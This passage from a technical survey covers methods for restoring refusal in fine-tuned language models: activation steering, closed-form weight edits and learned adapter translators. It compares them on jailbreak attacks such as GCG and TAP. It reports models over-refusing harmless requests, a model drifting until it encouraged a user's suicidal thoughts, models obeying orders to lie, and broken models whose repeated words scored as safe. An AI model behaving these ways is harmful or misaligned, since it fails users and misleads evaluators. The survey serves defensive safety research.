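The condition can be a topic instead of harmfulness. Lee and colleagues made vectors for topics such as health and legal advice. They also reversed the comparison to make a model refuse everything outside one topic, which worked better when that topic differed clearly from the rest.

CAST adds a similarity check to the vector addition at run time. According to *C-ΔΘ* (2026), the original code makes this check only while the model reads the prompt, which limits the extra computation. Harm that appears only in the answer would therefore not trigger steering.

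An all-or-nothing switch also depends heavily on how accurately it detects when to steer. *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (2025) used CAST to reduce toxic text and found that a strict condition often prevented steering, so a stronger vector didn't help. On Gemma-2-2B, CAST reduced toxicity only a little. It lowered general knowledge scores on Qwen-2.5-1.5B but not on the 7-billion-weight version, possibly because larger models represent the condition more clearly.

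### Steering that vanishes on harmless requests

AlphaSteer replaces the switch with a matrix Δ that computes a different push for each activation:

h′ = h + λΔh.

Sheng and colleagues want Δh to be close to zero on harmless requests and close to the refusal vector r on harmful ones. They build Δ in three steps.

1. They run 720 harmful prompts through the model, sort them by whether it refused or answered, and subtract the average activations to get r. Because both groups are harmful, the difference should represent refusal rather than harm.
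2. They record activations for about 14,000 harmless prompts and find the 60% of directions along which these activations are smallest. If the columns of Û are those directions, the projector P = ÛÛᵀ removes nearly all of a typical harmless activation.
3. They run 2,000 harmful prompts, collect the activations as the columns of H, and choose the matrix M that minimises

‖MPH − R‖² + a‖MP‖²,

where every column of R is a copy of r and the second term, weighted by a, discourages overfitting. Then Δ = MP. A formula gives the answer directly, so the method needs no gradient training. It took 90 seconds on Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 20 minutes for ordinary refusal training on the same amount of data.

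Suppose each activation has only two numbers. Harmless activations look like (2, 0) or (3, 0), a jailbreak gives (2, 2), and r is (0, 4). The matrix that erases the first number and doubles the second gives (3, 0) no push and the jailbreak the full push, (0, 4). A harmless request at (3, 0.5), which slightly resembles the jailbreak, gets a push of (0, 1), a quarter of the full strength, whereas CAST would give it either the full push or none.

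The first step could fail on a badly damaged model. If the model no longer refuses anything, it produces no examples of refusal, so r would have to come from its ancestor.

Multiplying by Δ takes more computation than adding a vector. In a model with 8 billion weights and a width of 4,096, it takes about 16.8 million multiplications per token in each steered layer, roughly 7% or 8% of the layer's normal computation. Sheng and colleagues steer only some of the middle layers.

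AlphaSteer raised the average share of jailbreaks refused from 48.0% to 91.9% for Llama, from 20.6% to 97.3% for Qwen and from 24.7% to 98.2% for Gemma. The share of harmless XSTest requests answered fell by less than 3 points in each model, and scores on school maths barely changed. The steering strength λ still has to be chosen carefully, because small changes can have a large effect. Against one attack that scrambles characters, the refusal rate rose from 2% at λ = 0.4 to 49% at 0.45 and 99% at 0.5.

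CAST did badly in the same comparison, refusing 67% to 81% of the jailbreaks and solving none of the maths problems on any model. Sheng and colleagues think it mistook maths for harmful requests. The total failure on maths may be due more to how they set up CAST than to the method itself.

### An independent test

In *PatchBench*, Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues (2026) tested all three methods and a fourth, AdaSteer, which varies the steering strength according to how harmful a request appears. For each model, they collected 50 harmful prompts that it had answered. Another model then wrote 19 harmful variants of each prompt, including paraphrases, translations and misspellings. It also wrote 10 harmless prompts for each, five that kept the original's structure and five that reused its harmful words. Each table cell gives the percentage of harmful prompts refused, then the percentage of harmless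 prompts answered.

| Method | Qwen-2.5-3B | Mistral-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 40.1 / 98.6 | 32.2 / 99.2 | 31.2 / 97.1 | 18.2 / 98.8 |
| Constant addition | 95.6 / 66.8 | 89.9 / 63.2 | 88.4 / 47.8 | 87.1 / 28.4 |
| CAST | 82.5 / 82.4 | 67.5 / 91.4 | 81.5 / 70.8 | 58.5 / 76.8 |
| AdaSteer | 87.9 / 84.4 | 77.2 / 96.0 | 88.5 / 65.3 | 87.6 / 86.7 |
| AlphaSteer | 92.5 / 94.2 | 73.2 / 95.8 | 87.7 / 73.8 | 65.8 / 94.8 |

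AlphaSteer was usually the best at preserving answers to harmless requests, but it made Llama refuse about a quarter of those requests, far more than its XSTest results would suggest. Most of the refused prompts had the same structure as a harmful one, so the method was probably reacting partly to the form of the request. It also lowered MMLU scores by 2.5 to 10.3 points. The mathematics protects only activations similar to those of the harmless calibration prompts, and other harmless requests can produce different activations.

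A general knowledge test can also miss this kind of damage. On Llama, CAST lowered the MMLU score by only 0.07 points, but the share of harmless prompts that the model answered fell by 26.3 points.

### What amplifying one feature costs

In *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues looked for refusal among the features that a sparse autoencoder finds in the activations, rather than subtracting averages to find it. Training a sparse autoencoder takes a lot of ordinary text but no prompts labelled harmful or harmless. They trained theirs on the sixth layer of Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model, and got 24,576 features.

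They then gave the model one request for a firebomb manual and listed the features that were active during its refusal. Fewer than 100 were active on at least two tokens. They tested the candidates on 250 other prompts, chose the feature with the strongest effect on refusal, and held it at a fixed high value whatever the input.

| Feature value | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused | MMLU | School maths |
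|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 58.3% | 6.0% | 68.8% | 82.5% |
| 10 | 90.7% | 40.6% | 58.6% | 70.0% |
| 12 | 96.0% | 68.4% | 36.0% | 35.6% |

The scores in the last two columns fell because the steered model made more mistakes, and on the multiple-choice questions it chose C far too often. O'Brien and colleagues found no refusals in the benchmark answers.

Amplifying a feature for Western philosophy also lowered performance, in some cases further than amplifying refusal did, and the model claimed that Alan Turing had created the Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles. The problem therefore seems to come from forcing a feature to a high value, not from refusal in particular. Steering Llama-3.1-8B also lowered its scores. A system prompt asking Phi-3 Mini to consider safety raised refusals less than steering did, to 69.5%, but left MMLU and maths scores almost unchanged.

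### Traits other than refusal

The same subtraction works for other traits if someone can produce text with and without them. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025), which popularised the approach, identifies directions for evil, sycophancy and the tendency to hallucinate, and uses them to monitor and control changes in a model's character.

These methods need little hand-written contrastive text, because the model writes most of it. *Persona Matters* (2026) uses 20 questions per trait. The model answers each one under an instruction to show the trait and again under an instruction to show its opposite. A second model scores the answers from 0 to 100 for the trait and for coherence, and only those with at least 50 on both count towards the averages. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) uses five pairs of opposing descriptions and 20 questions for each of four traits, including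 sycophancy, with another 20 questions for testing. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) covers 53 traits with 40 questions each, some of them specific to clinicians, teachers or AI agents.

Finding a direction for persona drift took far more text. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) studied how chat models slip out of their usual helpful character during a conversation. They had three models play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost. For each role, a model answered 240 questions under each of five instructions, giving 1,200 answers per role and 330,000 per model before filtering. They then subtracted the average activation across the roles from the average for the model's normal behaviour, and called the resulting direction the Assistant Axis.

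Coding and how-to questions kept the models near the Assistant end of the axis. Conversations with emotionally vulnerable users, or about the models' own nature, moved them away from it. In one simulated conversation, Llama-3.3-70B drifted until it encouraged a distressed user's suicidal thoughts.

Lu and colleagues correct drift by capping, which acts only when an activation leaves its normal range. If v is the axis scaled to length 1 and τ is the lower limit, an activation with v·h below τ becomes

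h + (τ − v·h)·v.

With a lower limit of 5, capping raises an activation of 3 to 5 and leaves an activation of 7 unchanged. Capping reduced harmful and bizarre answers without reducing the models' abilities, and also helped against jailbreaks that ask a model to play a character. If fine-tuning has already changed a model's character, the normal range would presumably have to come from its ancestor.

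### Do harmful requests have their own direction?

Steering seems to conflict with the work of Ponkshe and colleagues, who found no separate safety subspace in either weights or activations. They ran 5,000 maths problems and 5,000 prompts from each of two harmful collections through several models, then compared the main directions of the activations. The directions for harmful and harmless prompts overlapped more than chance would predict. In some cases a harmful set overlapped more with the maths problems than with the other harmful set. They concluded that models do not handle safe and unsafe requests in separate linear regions.

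Both results can be true, because the tests measure different things. Suppose each activation has two numbers. The first depends on the topic and has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 10 in both groups. The second averages 0 for harmless requests and 2 for harmful ones, with a standard deviation of 0.5. The first number accounts for over 95% of the squared size in both groups, so a test that keeps only enough of the main directions to reach 90% ignores the second number and finds complete overlap. But subtracting the harmless average from the harmful one gives (0, 2), and a cut-off of 1 on the second number sorts about 98% of the requests correctly.

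AlphaSteer relies on harmful requests differing from harmless ones in directions where harmless activations are small. It discards the directions in which harmless activations are large and works in the rest, whereas the overlap test starts from the largest directions. AlphaSteer refuses over 90% of jailbreaks and still answers most of XSTest, which would be very unlikely if harmful and harmless requests differed only in the large directions.

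The tests also recorded activations at different token positions. Ponkshe and colleagues used the last token the model generated, whereas Arditi and colleagues used tokens just before the answer, where the model is about to refuse or comply. Cao and colleagues' probes showed that a difference of a few tokens can matter a great deal.

A direction that controls refusal can also affect other behaviour. The side effects of constant addition and of amplifying a feature support Ponkshe and colleagues' broader claim that safety is entangled with other abilities. But their stronger claim, that safe and harmful behaviour cannot be separated linearly, is hard to reconcile with the success of those linear probes.

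Refusal probably involves more than one direction in the model's activations. According to *Minionese* (2026), Wollschläger and colleagues found families of directions that can control refusal, and Zhao and colleagues separated a direction for harmfulness from one for refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computed a direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal, such as refusing unsafe requests or ones beyond the model's abilities, and found that the directions differed. But steering with any of them produced much the same trade-off between refusal and over-refusal, so for repairing a model, choosing when to steer may matter more than finding a better direction.

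## Editing weights with a closed-form formula

A closed-form edit changes the weights to produce an effect similar to steering, so a copied checkpoint keeps it. The formula gives the new weights in one calculation, whereas gradient training would take many small steps. The edited model is an ordinary checkpoint that runs at normal speed, and a user can't undo the repair by changing the prompt. But someone has to supply the formula's inputs, which may be a few dozen prompts, another checkpoint or a written refusal.

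### Writing the refusal direction into the weights

The simplest way to make steering permanent would be to add the refusal direction to a layer's output as a constant. Llama and many other models have no constant terms there, so the edit has to change a matrix that multiplies the layer's input. Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025), in *Turning the Spell Around*, do this with a method called ROSI (rank-one safety injection):

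W′ = W + α·ŝ·w̄ᵀ.

W is a matrix that writes to the residual stream, ŝ is the refusal direction scaled to length 1, w̄ is the average of the rows of W, and α sets the strength. The added matrix has rank one, so it can change the output only along ŝ, whatever the input. ROSI makes this change to every matrix that writes to the residual stream.

To get ŝ, Abu Shairah and colleagues subtract average activations, as in steering, using 50 pairs of harmful and harmless instructions. They choose the layer using another set of prompts. ROSI therefore needs calibration prompts (access level 3) but not target answers or a second checkpoint.

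For an input x, the edit adds α(w̄·x)ŝ to the output. Because w̄ averages the rows of W, w̄·x is the average of all the numbers in the original output Wx. If ŝ = (0, 1) and α = 0.5, an output of (3, 4) has an average of 3.5 and becomes (3, 5.75), while (4, −3) has an average of 0.5 and becomes (4, −2.75). An output of (1, −3) has an average of −1, so the edit pushes it the wrong way, to (1, −3.5). The paper describes the push as small and consistent, but the formula does not tie its size or sign to harm. Only tests can show whether the pushes from all the matrices add up to more refusal.

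ROSI made models with intact safety training refuse harmful requests more often. Yi-6B-Chat's refusal rate on CatQA rose from 81.3% to 99.5%. On Qwen-2.5-7B, ROSI cut the success rate of WildJailbreak, a collection of harmful requests written as jailbreaks, from 90.7% to 36.7%. The smallest model, Qwen-2.5-0.5B, had the largest drop in harmless Alpaca instructions answered, from 98.6% to 91.4%.

### Two lessons from uncensored models

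A harder test used the Dolphin models, whose developers fine-tuned them to ignore safety. These models rarely refuse, which left little refusal to measure, so Abu Shairah and colleagues added a system prompt while they collected the activations. The prompt listed kinds of harmful request and told the model to begin each refusal with "I am sorry" or "I can't". They removed it before testing. The table shows the refusal rate on CatQA, then the success rate of WildJailbreak prompts, both as percentages, before and after applying the version of ROSI that used the system prompt.

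| Dolphin model | Refusal before | ROSI without system prompt | ROSI with system prompt | WildJailbreak before | WildJailbreak after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 23.5 | 18.4 | 46.0 | 98.5 | 88.9 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 50.0 | 33.6 | 86.0 | 96.7 | 70.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 65.8 | 88.9 | 100.0 | 94.0 | 82.8 |
| Mistral-24B | 64.4 | 47.8 | 92.0 | 87.5 | 63.2 |

The repair depends on getting the model to refuse while someone measures its activations. Without the system prompt, the 3B Qwen model's activations for harmful and harmless requests largely overlapped, and editing without the prompt made three of the four models refuse less. Using the prompt required no training, but someone still had to decide what the model should refuse and state it there.

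However, the drop to 33.6% may be partly due to the classifier that judged the answers. Llama Guard 3 scored the CatQA answers, while WildGuard scored answers to plain harmful requests from another collection, WildGuardTest. On those requests, the same edit reduced the 3B model's compliance from 28.4% to 18.4%.

A model that refuses plain harmful requests may still comply with disguised ones. After the repair, the 8B Llama model refused every CatQA question, but 82.8% of the WildJailbreak prompts still succeeded. It also answered 14.3% of WildGuardTest's plain harmful requests. A perfect score on one list of direct questions is therefore weak evidence of safety, and Abu Shairah and colleagues recommend using ROSI alongside other defences.

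In the appendix experiment most relevant to repair, Abu Shairah and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat with LoRA on Dolly, and its refusal rate fell from 99.8% to 82.7%. Applying ROSI, their rank-one weight edit, afterwards raised the rate only to 85.5%. Applying it before the fine-tuning worked much better, giving a rate of 98.6%. Safe LoRA, which projects parts of the fine-tuning update, reached 95.5%. They conclude that a rank-one change can't easily recover safety representations once fine-tuning has disrupted them. Another possibility is that a damaged model is a poor source for the safety direction ROSI uses.

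### SPECTRA: a push that depends on the input

SPECTRA (Chhabra et al., November 2026) instead takes the direction from the aligned ancestor and replaces ROSI's average of the outputs with a measure meant to respond to harm. The edit has four steps.

1. They find the ancestor's refusal direction r with the recipe of Arditi and colleagues.
2. They run harmful prompts through the damaged model and record the inputs X that reach a matrix W while the model processes the response. W is the attention or MLP output matrix of one chosen layer.
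3. They take the first ρ main directions of the outputs WX as the columns of U, which gives the projector Π = UUᵀ.
4. They replace W with

W′ = W + α·r·rᵀ·ΠW.

No one has to write target answers.

Chhabra and colleagues prove that this edit is the same as steering with a strength that depends on the input. If h = Wx is the original output, then

W′x = Wx + α·r·rᵀΠWx = h + β·r, where β = α·rᵀΠh.

The number β measures how much of h remains along r after the projection. Suppose that r = (0, 1), α = 0.5 and Π projects onto the direction (0.6, 0.8). The activation (3, 4) is 5 times (0.6, 0.8), so the projection leaves it unchanged. Its component along r is 4, so β is 0.5 × 4 = 2 and the new activation is (3, 6). The activation (4, −3) is at right angles to (0.6, 0.8), so its projection is zero and the edit does not change it.

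The push can also be negative. For (−4, 2), the projection is (−0.48, −0.64), so β is −0.32 and the result is (−4, 1.68). Here the edit shrinks the activation's positive component along the refusal direction. To check that the edit responds to harm, Chhabra and colleagues compared the absolute value of rᵀΠh on harmful and harmless prompts, which hides the sign of the push. Their other measurements indicate that the average push on harmful prompts is towards refusal, but don't rule out that some harmful requests are pushed the other way.

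### Where the selectivity comes from

The edit's effect depended heavily on which model the refusal direction came from. Chhabra and colleagues tried a simpler edit without the projector, W′ = W + α·r·rᵀW, on a Llama-2 model fine-tuned for medicine. GCG, an attack that appends an optimised string of characters to a request, succeeded 31% of the time before the edit, 25% after an edit with the damaged model's own direction, and 4% after an edit with the ancestor's direction in the same layer. This may help explain why ROSI did so little after fine-tuning.

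At the last token before the answer, the push along the ancestor's direction was much larger for harmful prompts than for harmless ones, while the push along the damaged model's direction was only slightly larger. Both tests used the same projector, so the selectivity seems to come mainly from r.

The projector's contribution is less clear. It kept 2,096 of 4,096 directions on the medical and finance versions of Llama-2, and 3,096 on the law version. A random activation would keep about half of its squared length in the first two cases and three quarters in the third, so harmless requests will rarely be at right angles to everything the projector keeps. The edit without the projector also did slightly better against GCG than the full method (4% against 6%). Chhabra and colleagues designed the projector to prevent side effects, but they report no false refusals for the version without it.

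Fine-tuning had weakened the signal along each refusal direction by roughly a quarter at the edited layer. Almost all of this loss came from earlier layers, which passed on weaker inputs, rather than from the edited layer's own weights. SPECTRA therefore compensates for the damage downstream instead of reversing it. Guo and colleagues instead located the main disturbance in the last layers, though they studied different models and much harsher fine-tuning.

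### Five repaired models

The tests covered five published fine-tunes, three of Llama-2-7B-Chat and two of Gemma-2-9B. Each cell shows the attack success rate in percent before and after SPECTRA. Adversarial decoding manipulates how the model picks its next words, GPTFuzz generates variations on known jailbreaks, and TAP uses another model to refine an attack. The last column is for harmful requests from the model's own field.

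| Model | GCG | Adversarial decoding | GPTFuzz | TAP | Own field |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, medicine | 31.0 / 6.0 | 18.4 / 9.6 | 8.8 / 0.0 | 22.0 / 0.0 | 28.8 / 11.6 |
| Llama-2, law | 66.0 / 43.0 | 29.6 / 23.2 | 15.0 / 13.0 | 58.0 / 0.0 | 17.0 / 6.5 |
| Llama-2, finance | 62.0 / 47.0 | 29.0 / 29.0 | 7.8 / 7.8 | 28.0 / 0.0 | 8.5 / 7.1 |
| Gemma-2, medicine | 36.0 / 0.0 | 9.4 / 5.6 | 68.6 / 7.0 | 36.0 / 0.0 | 20.0 / 5.4 |
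| Gemma-2, finance | 66.0 / 1.0 | 49.2 / 16.0 | 64.7 / 0.0 | 8.0 / 10.0 | 71.8 / 7.0 |

The repair worked very well on Gemma, and the GCG results there are especially convincing because the attack optimised its strings against the repaired models too. The repair was weak on the law and finance versions of Llama-2. GCG still succeeded more than 40% of the time on both, and two of the attacks worked exactly as well on the finance model as they had before the repair.

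Before the edit, four of the five models answered at most 1% of the plain AdvBench requests, so there was little to repair. Only the finance version of Gemma was clearly damaged, answering 21%. Chhabra and colleagues don't give the ancestors' rates under the same attacks, so the table shows a gain in resistance to jailbreaks but not how much of that gain restores resistance that fine-tuning removed.

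The edit mostly preserved the models' skills. Scores in each model's own field changed by about 3 points at most. The largest drop on a general test was 5 points, for the finance version of Gemma on yes-or-no reading questions.

Chhabra and colleagues tuned the edit for each model, choosing a layer, a rank and separate strengths (α) for the attention and MLP matrices. The strengths ranged from 0.03 to 0.1 for Llama-2. For Gemma, they used 0.01 for attention and did not edit the MLP. If r has length 1, a strength of 0.01 can change the output by at most 1% of its length, which would hardly explain such large gains. But the formula doesn't scale r to length 1, and the change grows with the square of r's length. Values of α may therefore not be comparable between models, and a new user would have to find a suitable value by testing on harmful prompts.

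A model's original safety training may also limit what a small edit can do. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) used three methods to train three models to refuse: ordinary fine-tuning on examples, fine-tuning on examples with written reasoning, and preference training. The method changed how the models computed refusal, even after controlling for the data. No method produced refusal that at once was spread over many components, left general ability intact and could be corrected with small, targeted edits.

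### How often the repaired models refuse harmless requests

Chhabra and colleagues gave each model 1,000 harmless Alpaca instructions before and after repair and used Gemini 2.5 Pro to count refusals. They compared SPECTRA with ROSI, constant addition of a refusal vector, CAST (conditional steering), SafeMERGE (selective merging) and Steer2Edit, which converts steering vectors into edits of individual model components. The table gives the change in refusal rate in percentage points.

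| Model | Constant addition | CAST | Steer2Edit | SafeMERGE | ROSI | SPECTRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2, finance | 91.2 | 55.8 | 18.8 | 16.4 | 7.3 | 1.3 |
| Gemma-2, medicine | 88.9 | 65.9 | 17.4 | 11.2 | 5.7 | 0.3 |
| Llama-2, finance | 93.4 | 61.8 | 22.5 | 13.7 | 9.5 | 0.1 |
| Llama-2, law | 97.9 | 62.4 | 21.6 | 19.1 | 6.9 | −0.8 |
| Llama-2, medicine | 98.5 | 63.8 | 20.4 | 14.4 | 8.1 | 0.2 |
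| Average | 94.0 | 61.9 | 20.1 | 15.0 | 7.5 | 0.2 |

SPECTRA's own results are good evidence that it adds few refusals of ordinary requests. The comparison with other methods is much weaker evidence, because it doesn't show how safe each method made the models, and a stronger intervention usually causes more refusals. Some of the other methods also did far worse in this comparison than elsewhere. For example, CAST hardly raised refusals of Alpaca instructions in its developers' tests, but here refusals rose by an average of 61.9 points.

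The test was also easy for SPECTRA, because the harmless prompts used to compute its refusal direction came from Alpaca too. Harmless requests that look dangerous would have been a harder test.

### Carrying safety from English to other languages

Safety training is mostly in English, and models are often less safe in other languages. A refusal direction transfers between languages to some extent. When Abu Shairah and colleagues applied ROSI to Yi-6B-Chat using a direction computed from English prompts, the model's refusal rate in Arabic rose from 34.6% to 77.8%. A direction computed from Arabic prompts raised it only to 50.9%, presumably because the model's refusals in Arabic were too weak to measure well.

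*Multilingual Safety Alignment Via Sparse Weight Editing* (Liang, Wang and Wang, ICML 2026) uses English as the reference for making a model safer in other languages. The method first looks for "safety neurons", MLP units that are much more active on harmful requests than on harmless ones. Amplifying the English safety neurons made the model safer in several languages, but by very different amounts. Languages with little training data shared fewer of these neurons with English, so for them amplification mostly strengthened the wrong pattern of activity.

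Their edit instead changes the weights that feed the safety neurons, W_S. Let X hold the inputs that harmful requests in another language produce, one request per row, and let Y hold the safety neurons' activations for the same requests in English. The gap to close is D = Y − XW_S. The edit ΔW minimises

‖XΔW − D‖² + γ‖X_safe ΔW‖² + λ‖ΔW‖²,

where X_safe holds inputs from harmless requests. The first term closes the gap, the second keeps harmless requests as they were, and the third keeps the edit small. The solution is

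ΔW = (XᵀX + γX_safeᵀX_safe + λI)⁻¹XᵀD.

A final step reduces this matrix to a low rank. On one model, any rank from 4 to 512 gave about the same safety.

Suppose one safety neuron has two inputs. A harmful request in Bengali gives the inputs (1, 1), and the neuron's activation is 2 too low. A harmless request gives (1, 0). If λ is close to zero, the solution is close to (0, 2), which adds 1·0 + 1·2 = 2 to the activation for the harmful request and nothing for the harmless one.

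The method needs harmful and harmless prompts with their translations, but no target answers or second checkpoint. Liang and colleagues translated the prompts by machine and tested the method with 313 harmful requests in eight languages. The table shows how many requests received an unsafe answer from the original model, the edited model, and a model trained with MPO, a gradient-based method that brings safety in other languages closer to the level in English.

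| Model | English | Japanese | Bengali | Hebrew |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 6 / 0 / 0 | 149 / 81 / 78 | 179 / 144 / 152 | 109 / 115 / 135 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 6 / 4 / 4 | 79 / 34 / 50 | 110 / 65 / 91 | 39 / 46 / 36 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 61 / 14 / 16 | 81 / 15 / 16 | 157 / 112 / 67 | 100 / 41 / 32 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 16 / 3 / 6 | 39 / 9 / 8 | 98 / 60 / 25 | 48 / 24 / 17 |

The edit worked well in Japanese but left many unsafe answers in Bengali, and in Hebrew it made both Llama models slightly worse. Training was clearly better than the edit for the Qwen models in Bengali. Using both was usually best, and it reduced Qwen-2.5-7B's unsafe answers in Bengali to 11.

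The edit also reduced Qwen-2.5-3B's unsafe answers from 61 to 14 in English and from 64 to 4 in Chinese, so it did more than bring Chinese up to the original English standard. It probably made the model more likely to refuse in general, but Liang and colleagues checked only maths and general knowledge for side effects, not whether the model refused harmless requests. The choice of calibration material also matters. Without the term for harmless prompts, the smallest Llama's multilingual maths score fell from 18.4% to 11.0%, while its safety barely changed.

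All these models still had their original safety training. If fine-tuning has also weakened refusal in English, the English activations are a poor target. The target activations might then have to come from the ancestor, which no one in this experiment tried.

### Treating refusal as a fact to edit

Researchers developed another family of formulas to correct facts. ROME, from 2022, and its successor MEMIT treat the second matrix of an MLP as a memory. The input vector k acts as a key, representing for example the name of a country, and the output vector v carries what the model associates with it, such as the capital. Changing the matrix so that k produces a different v changes the fact the model recalls.

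Wang, Weng and colleagues (2025), in *DELMAN*, use this formula to connect harmful words with a refusal. They take 200 harmful requests and have GPT-4 pick out the dangerous word or phrase in each. GPT-4 also writes five sentences around each phrase, and the average of the activations at that phrase becomes the key. Gradient descent then finds a value v that makes the model reply "I'm sorry, I can't assist with that." A penalty keeps the reply to a neutral question, "What is" followed by the phrase, close to the original. Finally, with the keys as columns of K and the values as columns of V, the edit is

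W′ = W + RKᵀ(C + KKᵀ)⁻¹, where R = V − WK.

R is the difference between the wanted and the current outputs. C summarises the keys that ordinary Wikipedia text produces, and it protects existing associations. For a single key of length 1 and C equal to c times the identity matrix, the edit closes 1/(1 + c) of the difference, which is all of it at c = 0 and half at c = 1. The edit makes smaller changes in directions that ordinary text uses heavily.

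Only this last step is closed-form, because finding v takes 25 gradient steps. DELMAN also needs a target answer, and it uses one stock refusal for all 200 requests. This is very little new supervision, but it puts the method at access level 5 as well as level 3.

The edit lowered the average success rate of three jailbreak attacks from 82.1% to 6.7% on Vicuna-7B, a weakly aligned model, and from 23.2% to 0.1% on Llama-2. Fine-tuning with LoRA on the same requests, with a separate GPT-4 refusal for each, lowered it only to 23.2% on Vicuna and 8.6% on Llama-2. In a conversation test scored out of 10, Vicuna stayed at about 6.8, while Llama-2 fell from 6.89 to 6.31. Editing against one category of harm often protected against others, probably because the keys for harmful words from different categories overlap. The same overlap could make the model refuse harmless requests that contain a dangerous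 word. The evaluation had no test set of such requests, and the penalty covers only questions of the form "What is X?"

### When a broken model counts as a safe one

*Detoxifying Large Language Models via Knowledge Editing* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) argues that fact-editing methods are hard to apply directly to harmful requests, because an attack often runs over several sentences and has no clear subject. The paper's own method, DINM, is a knowledge-editing method but uses gradient steps throughout. It needs one attack prompt with a safe and an unsafe answer, plus an ordinary question whose answer should stay the same. DINM finds the layer where the activations for the safe and unsafe answers differ most, then trains one matrix in that layer for a few steps.

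Using that single example raised the average share of safe answers to other attacks and questions from 43.5% to 86.7% on Llama-2-7B-Chat and from 47.3% to 96.8% on Mistral-7B. Mistral's score for summarising text fell from 16.4 to 13.0, and its score on knowledge questions fell from 51.2 to 47.5.

Some of these gains may not be real. *On the Robustness of Knowledge Editing for Detoxification* (Dong, Tang and colleagues, 2026) repeated the edit on six models and checked the output for repetition. With a fairly high learning rate and ten steps, unsafe answers almost disappeared, but Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Ministral-8B produced almost nothing but repeated words, such as "Car. Car. Car. Car." A safety classifier counts this output as safe, which Dong and colleagues call pseudo-detoxification. Gentler settings caused less repetition but left more unsafe answers. Under DINM, only Qwen2-7B avoided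 the problem.

Edits also interfered with one another. Dong and colleagues applied ten edits in a row and tested the model on all ten harmful requests after each. The number of unsafe or repetitive answers fell steadily only on Llama-2-7B. Even Qwen2-7B got worse after more than eight edits. Most models edited in English gained little protection in other languages. DELMAN did better with successive edits. Its developers applied four, and each kept its effect, but they didn't check the replies to harmful requests for repetition.

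Removing directions from a model's weights can also break the model. ProFS, the method in *Model Editing as a Robust and Denoised variant of DPO* (2024), removes directions linked to toxic text and needs as few as 50 examples. GPT-2 produced nonsense when the edit also removed the direction of the average text.

### Orders to lie or to be sexist

Formula-based edits can target behaviour other than refusal. In October 2026, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Resisting Harmful Instructions through Training-Free Weight Editing*, used them to stop models from obeying orders to lie. They wrote 25 questions in two versions, one requesting a false answer and one a true answer, and measured how active each input to a matrix was under both. An input j gets the contrast

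cⱼ = v·n(false) − (1 − v)·n(true), with v = 0.27,

where n is its average activity. The contrast is positive only if the input is at least 2.7 times as active under orders to lie. Activities of 6 and 2 give 0.16, for example, while 5 and 2 give −0.11. Each weight's score is its size multiplied by cⱼ. The edit then shrinks, deletes or reverses the 4% of weights with the highest scores in each matrix.

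Across five models told to deceive, the edit raised the average share of honest answers from 63.0% to 84.9% on one test and from 54.5% to 79.4% on another. A separate edit, built from 25 questions about gender, cut the share of sexist answers to sexist instructions from 57.9% to 24.3%. A system prompt asking for fairness cut it to 30.2% by itself, and the prompt and edit together cut it to 11.9%. Neither edit needs target answers, but both need test questions for choosing the settings.

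The edited models also became worse at legitimate tasks. Four models complied less often with acceptable requests for false statements, such as fiction, with drops of 8 to 29 points, mostly because they corrected the facts instead. In multi-turn conversations, two of four models became less honest than before the edit. The edit did not affect lies that a model tells because of an incentive in its situation, without being told to lie.

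## Repair tools trained once on other models

A formula for editing weights needs new inputs for each damaged model. A network can instead learn the correction once, from many fine-tuned models and safer versions of them. Other people can then run the trained network on their own models. They need the network but no safety data, which puts this approach at access level 4.

### Learning from pairs of adapters

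In *You Snooze, You Lose*, Arazzi, Kembu and colleagues (2026) built a tool of this kind, NeWTral (neural weight translation). It turns a LoRA adapter published without safety training into a safer version, using only the adapter's weights.

The tests covered seven base models with 7 to 72 billion weights, from the Llama, Mistral, Qwen and Gemma families. No one had trained these models to refuse, so there was no earlier safety to restore and no aligned version to average weights with. The aim was to make each adapter refuse as it would have if its maker had included safety data in its training. The results are therefore only indirect evidence about repairing an aligned model that fine-tuning has damaged.

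Arazzi and colleagues collected about ten sets of questions and answers for each of eight fields, including medicine, law and chemistry. They trained two adapters on each set, one on the questions and answers alone and the other also on PKU-SafeRLHF, a public collection of human judgements about safe and unsafe replies. They used eight pairs of adapters per field to train the tool and kept the rest for testing.

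An adapter stores each weight update as two thin matrices, B and A. NeWTral translates them separately, using one network for each matrix shape, and then multiplies the results. Because the same shapes appear in every layer, one adapter for the 28-layer Qwen-2.5-7B provides at least 28 training examples for each shape.

### A cautious translator and an aggressive one

NeWTral combines two translators. The cautious one uses flow matching, which learns how to move from an unsafe matrix to its safe counterpart. Training places a point on the straight line between them,

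x(t) = (1−t)·w_unsafe + t·w_safe,

where t runs from 0 to 1. The network receives this point, t and the unsafe matrix, and learns to predict the direction of travel, w_safe − w_unsafe. To repair a new adapter, it starts from the unsafe weights and takes many small steps in the directions it predicts.

The aggressive translator is an ordinary MLP that outputs a matrix in a single pass. Training minimises the squared distance between its output and the safe matrix. Its hidden layers are only 512 numbers wide, while a LoRA matrix of 4,096 by 32 holds 131,072, so they lose much of the information specific to an adapter.

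The MLP learned to produce almost the same adapter for every field, and most of the expertise disappeared. Arazzi and colleagues measured the average cosine similarity between the updates of adapters from different fields. It was 0.034 for the unsafe adapters and 0.085 for the ones trained with safety data. Flow matching gave 0.083, very close to real safety training, but the MLP gave 0.909.

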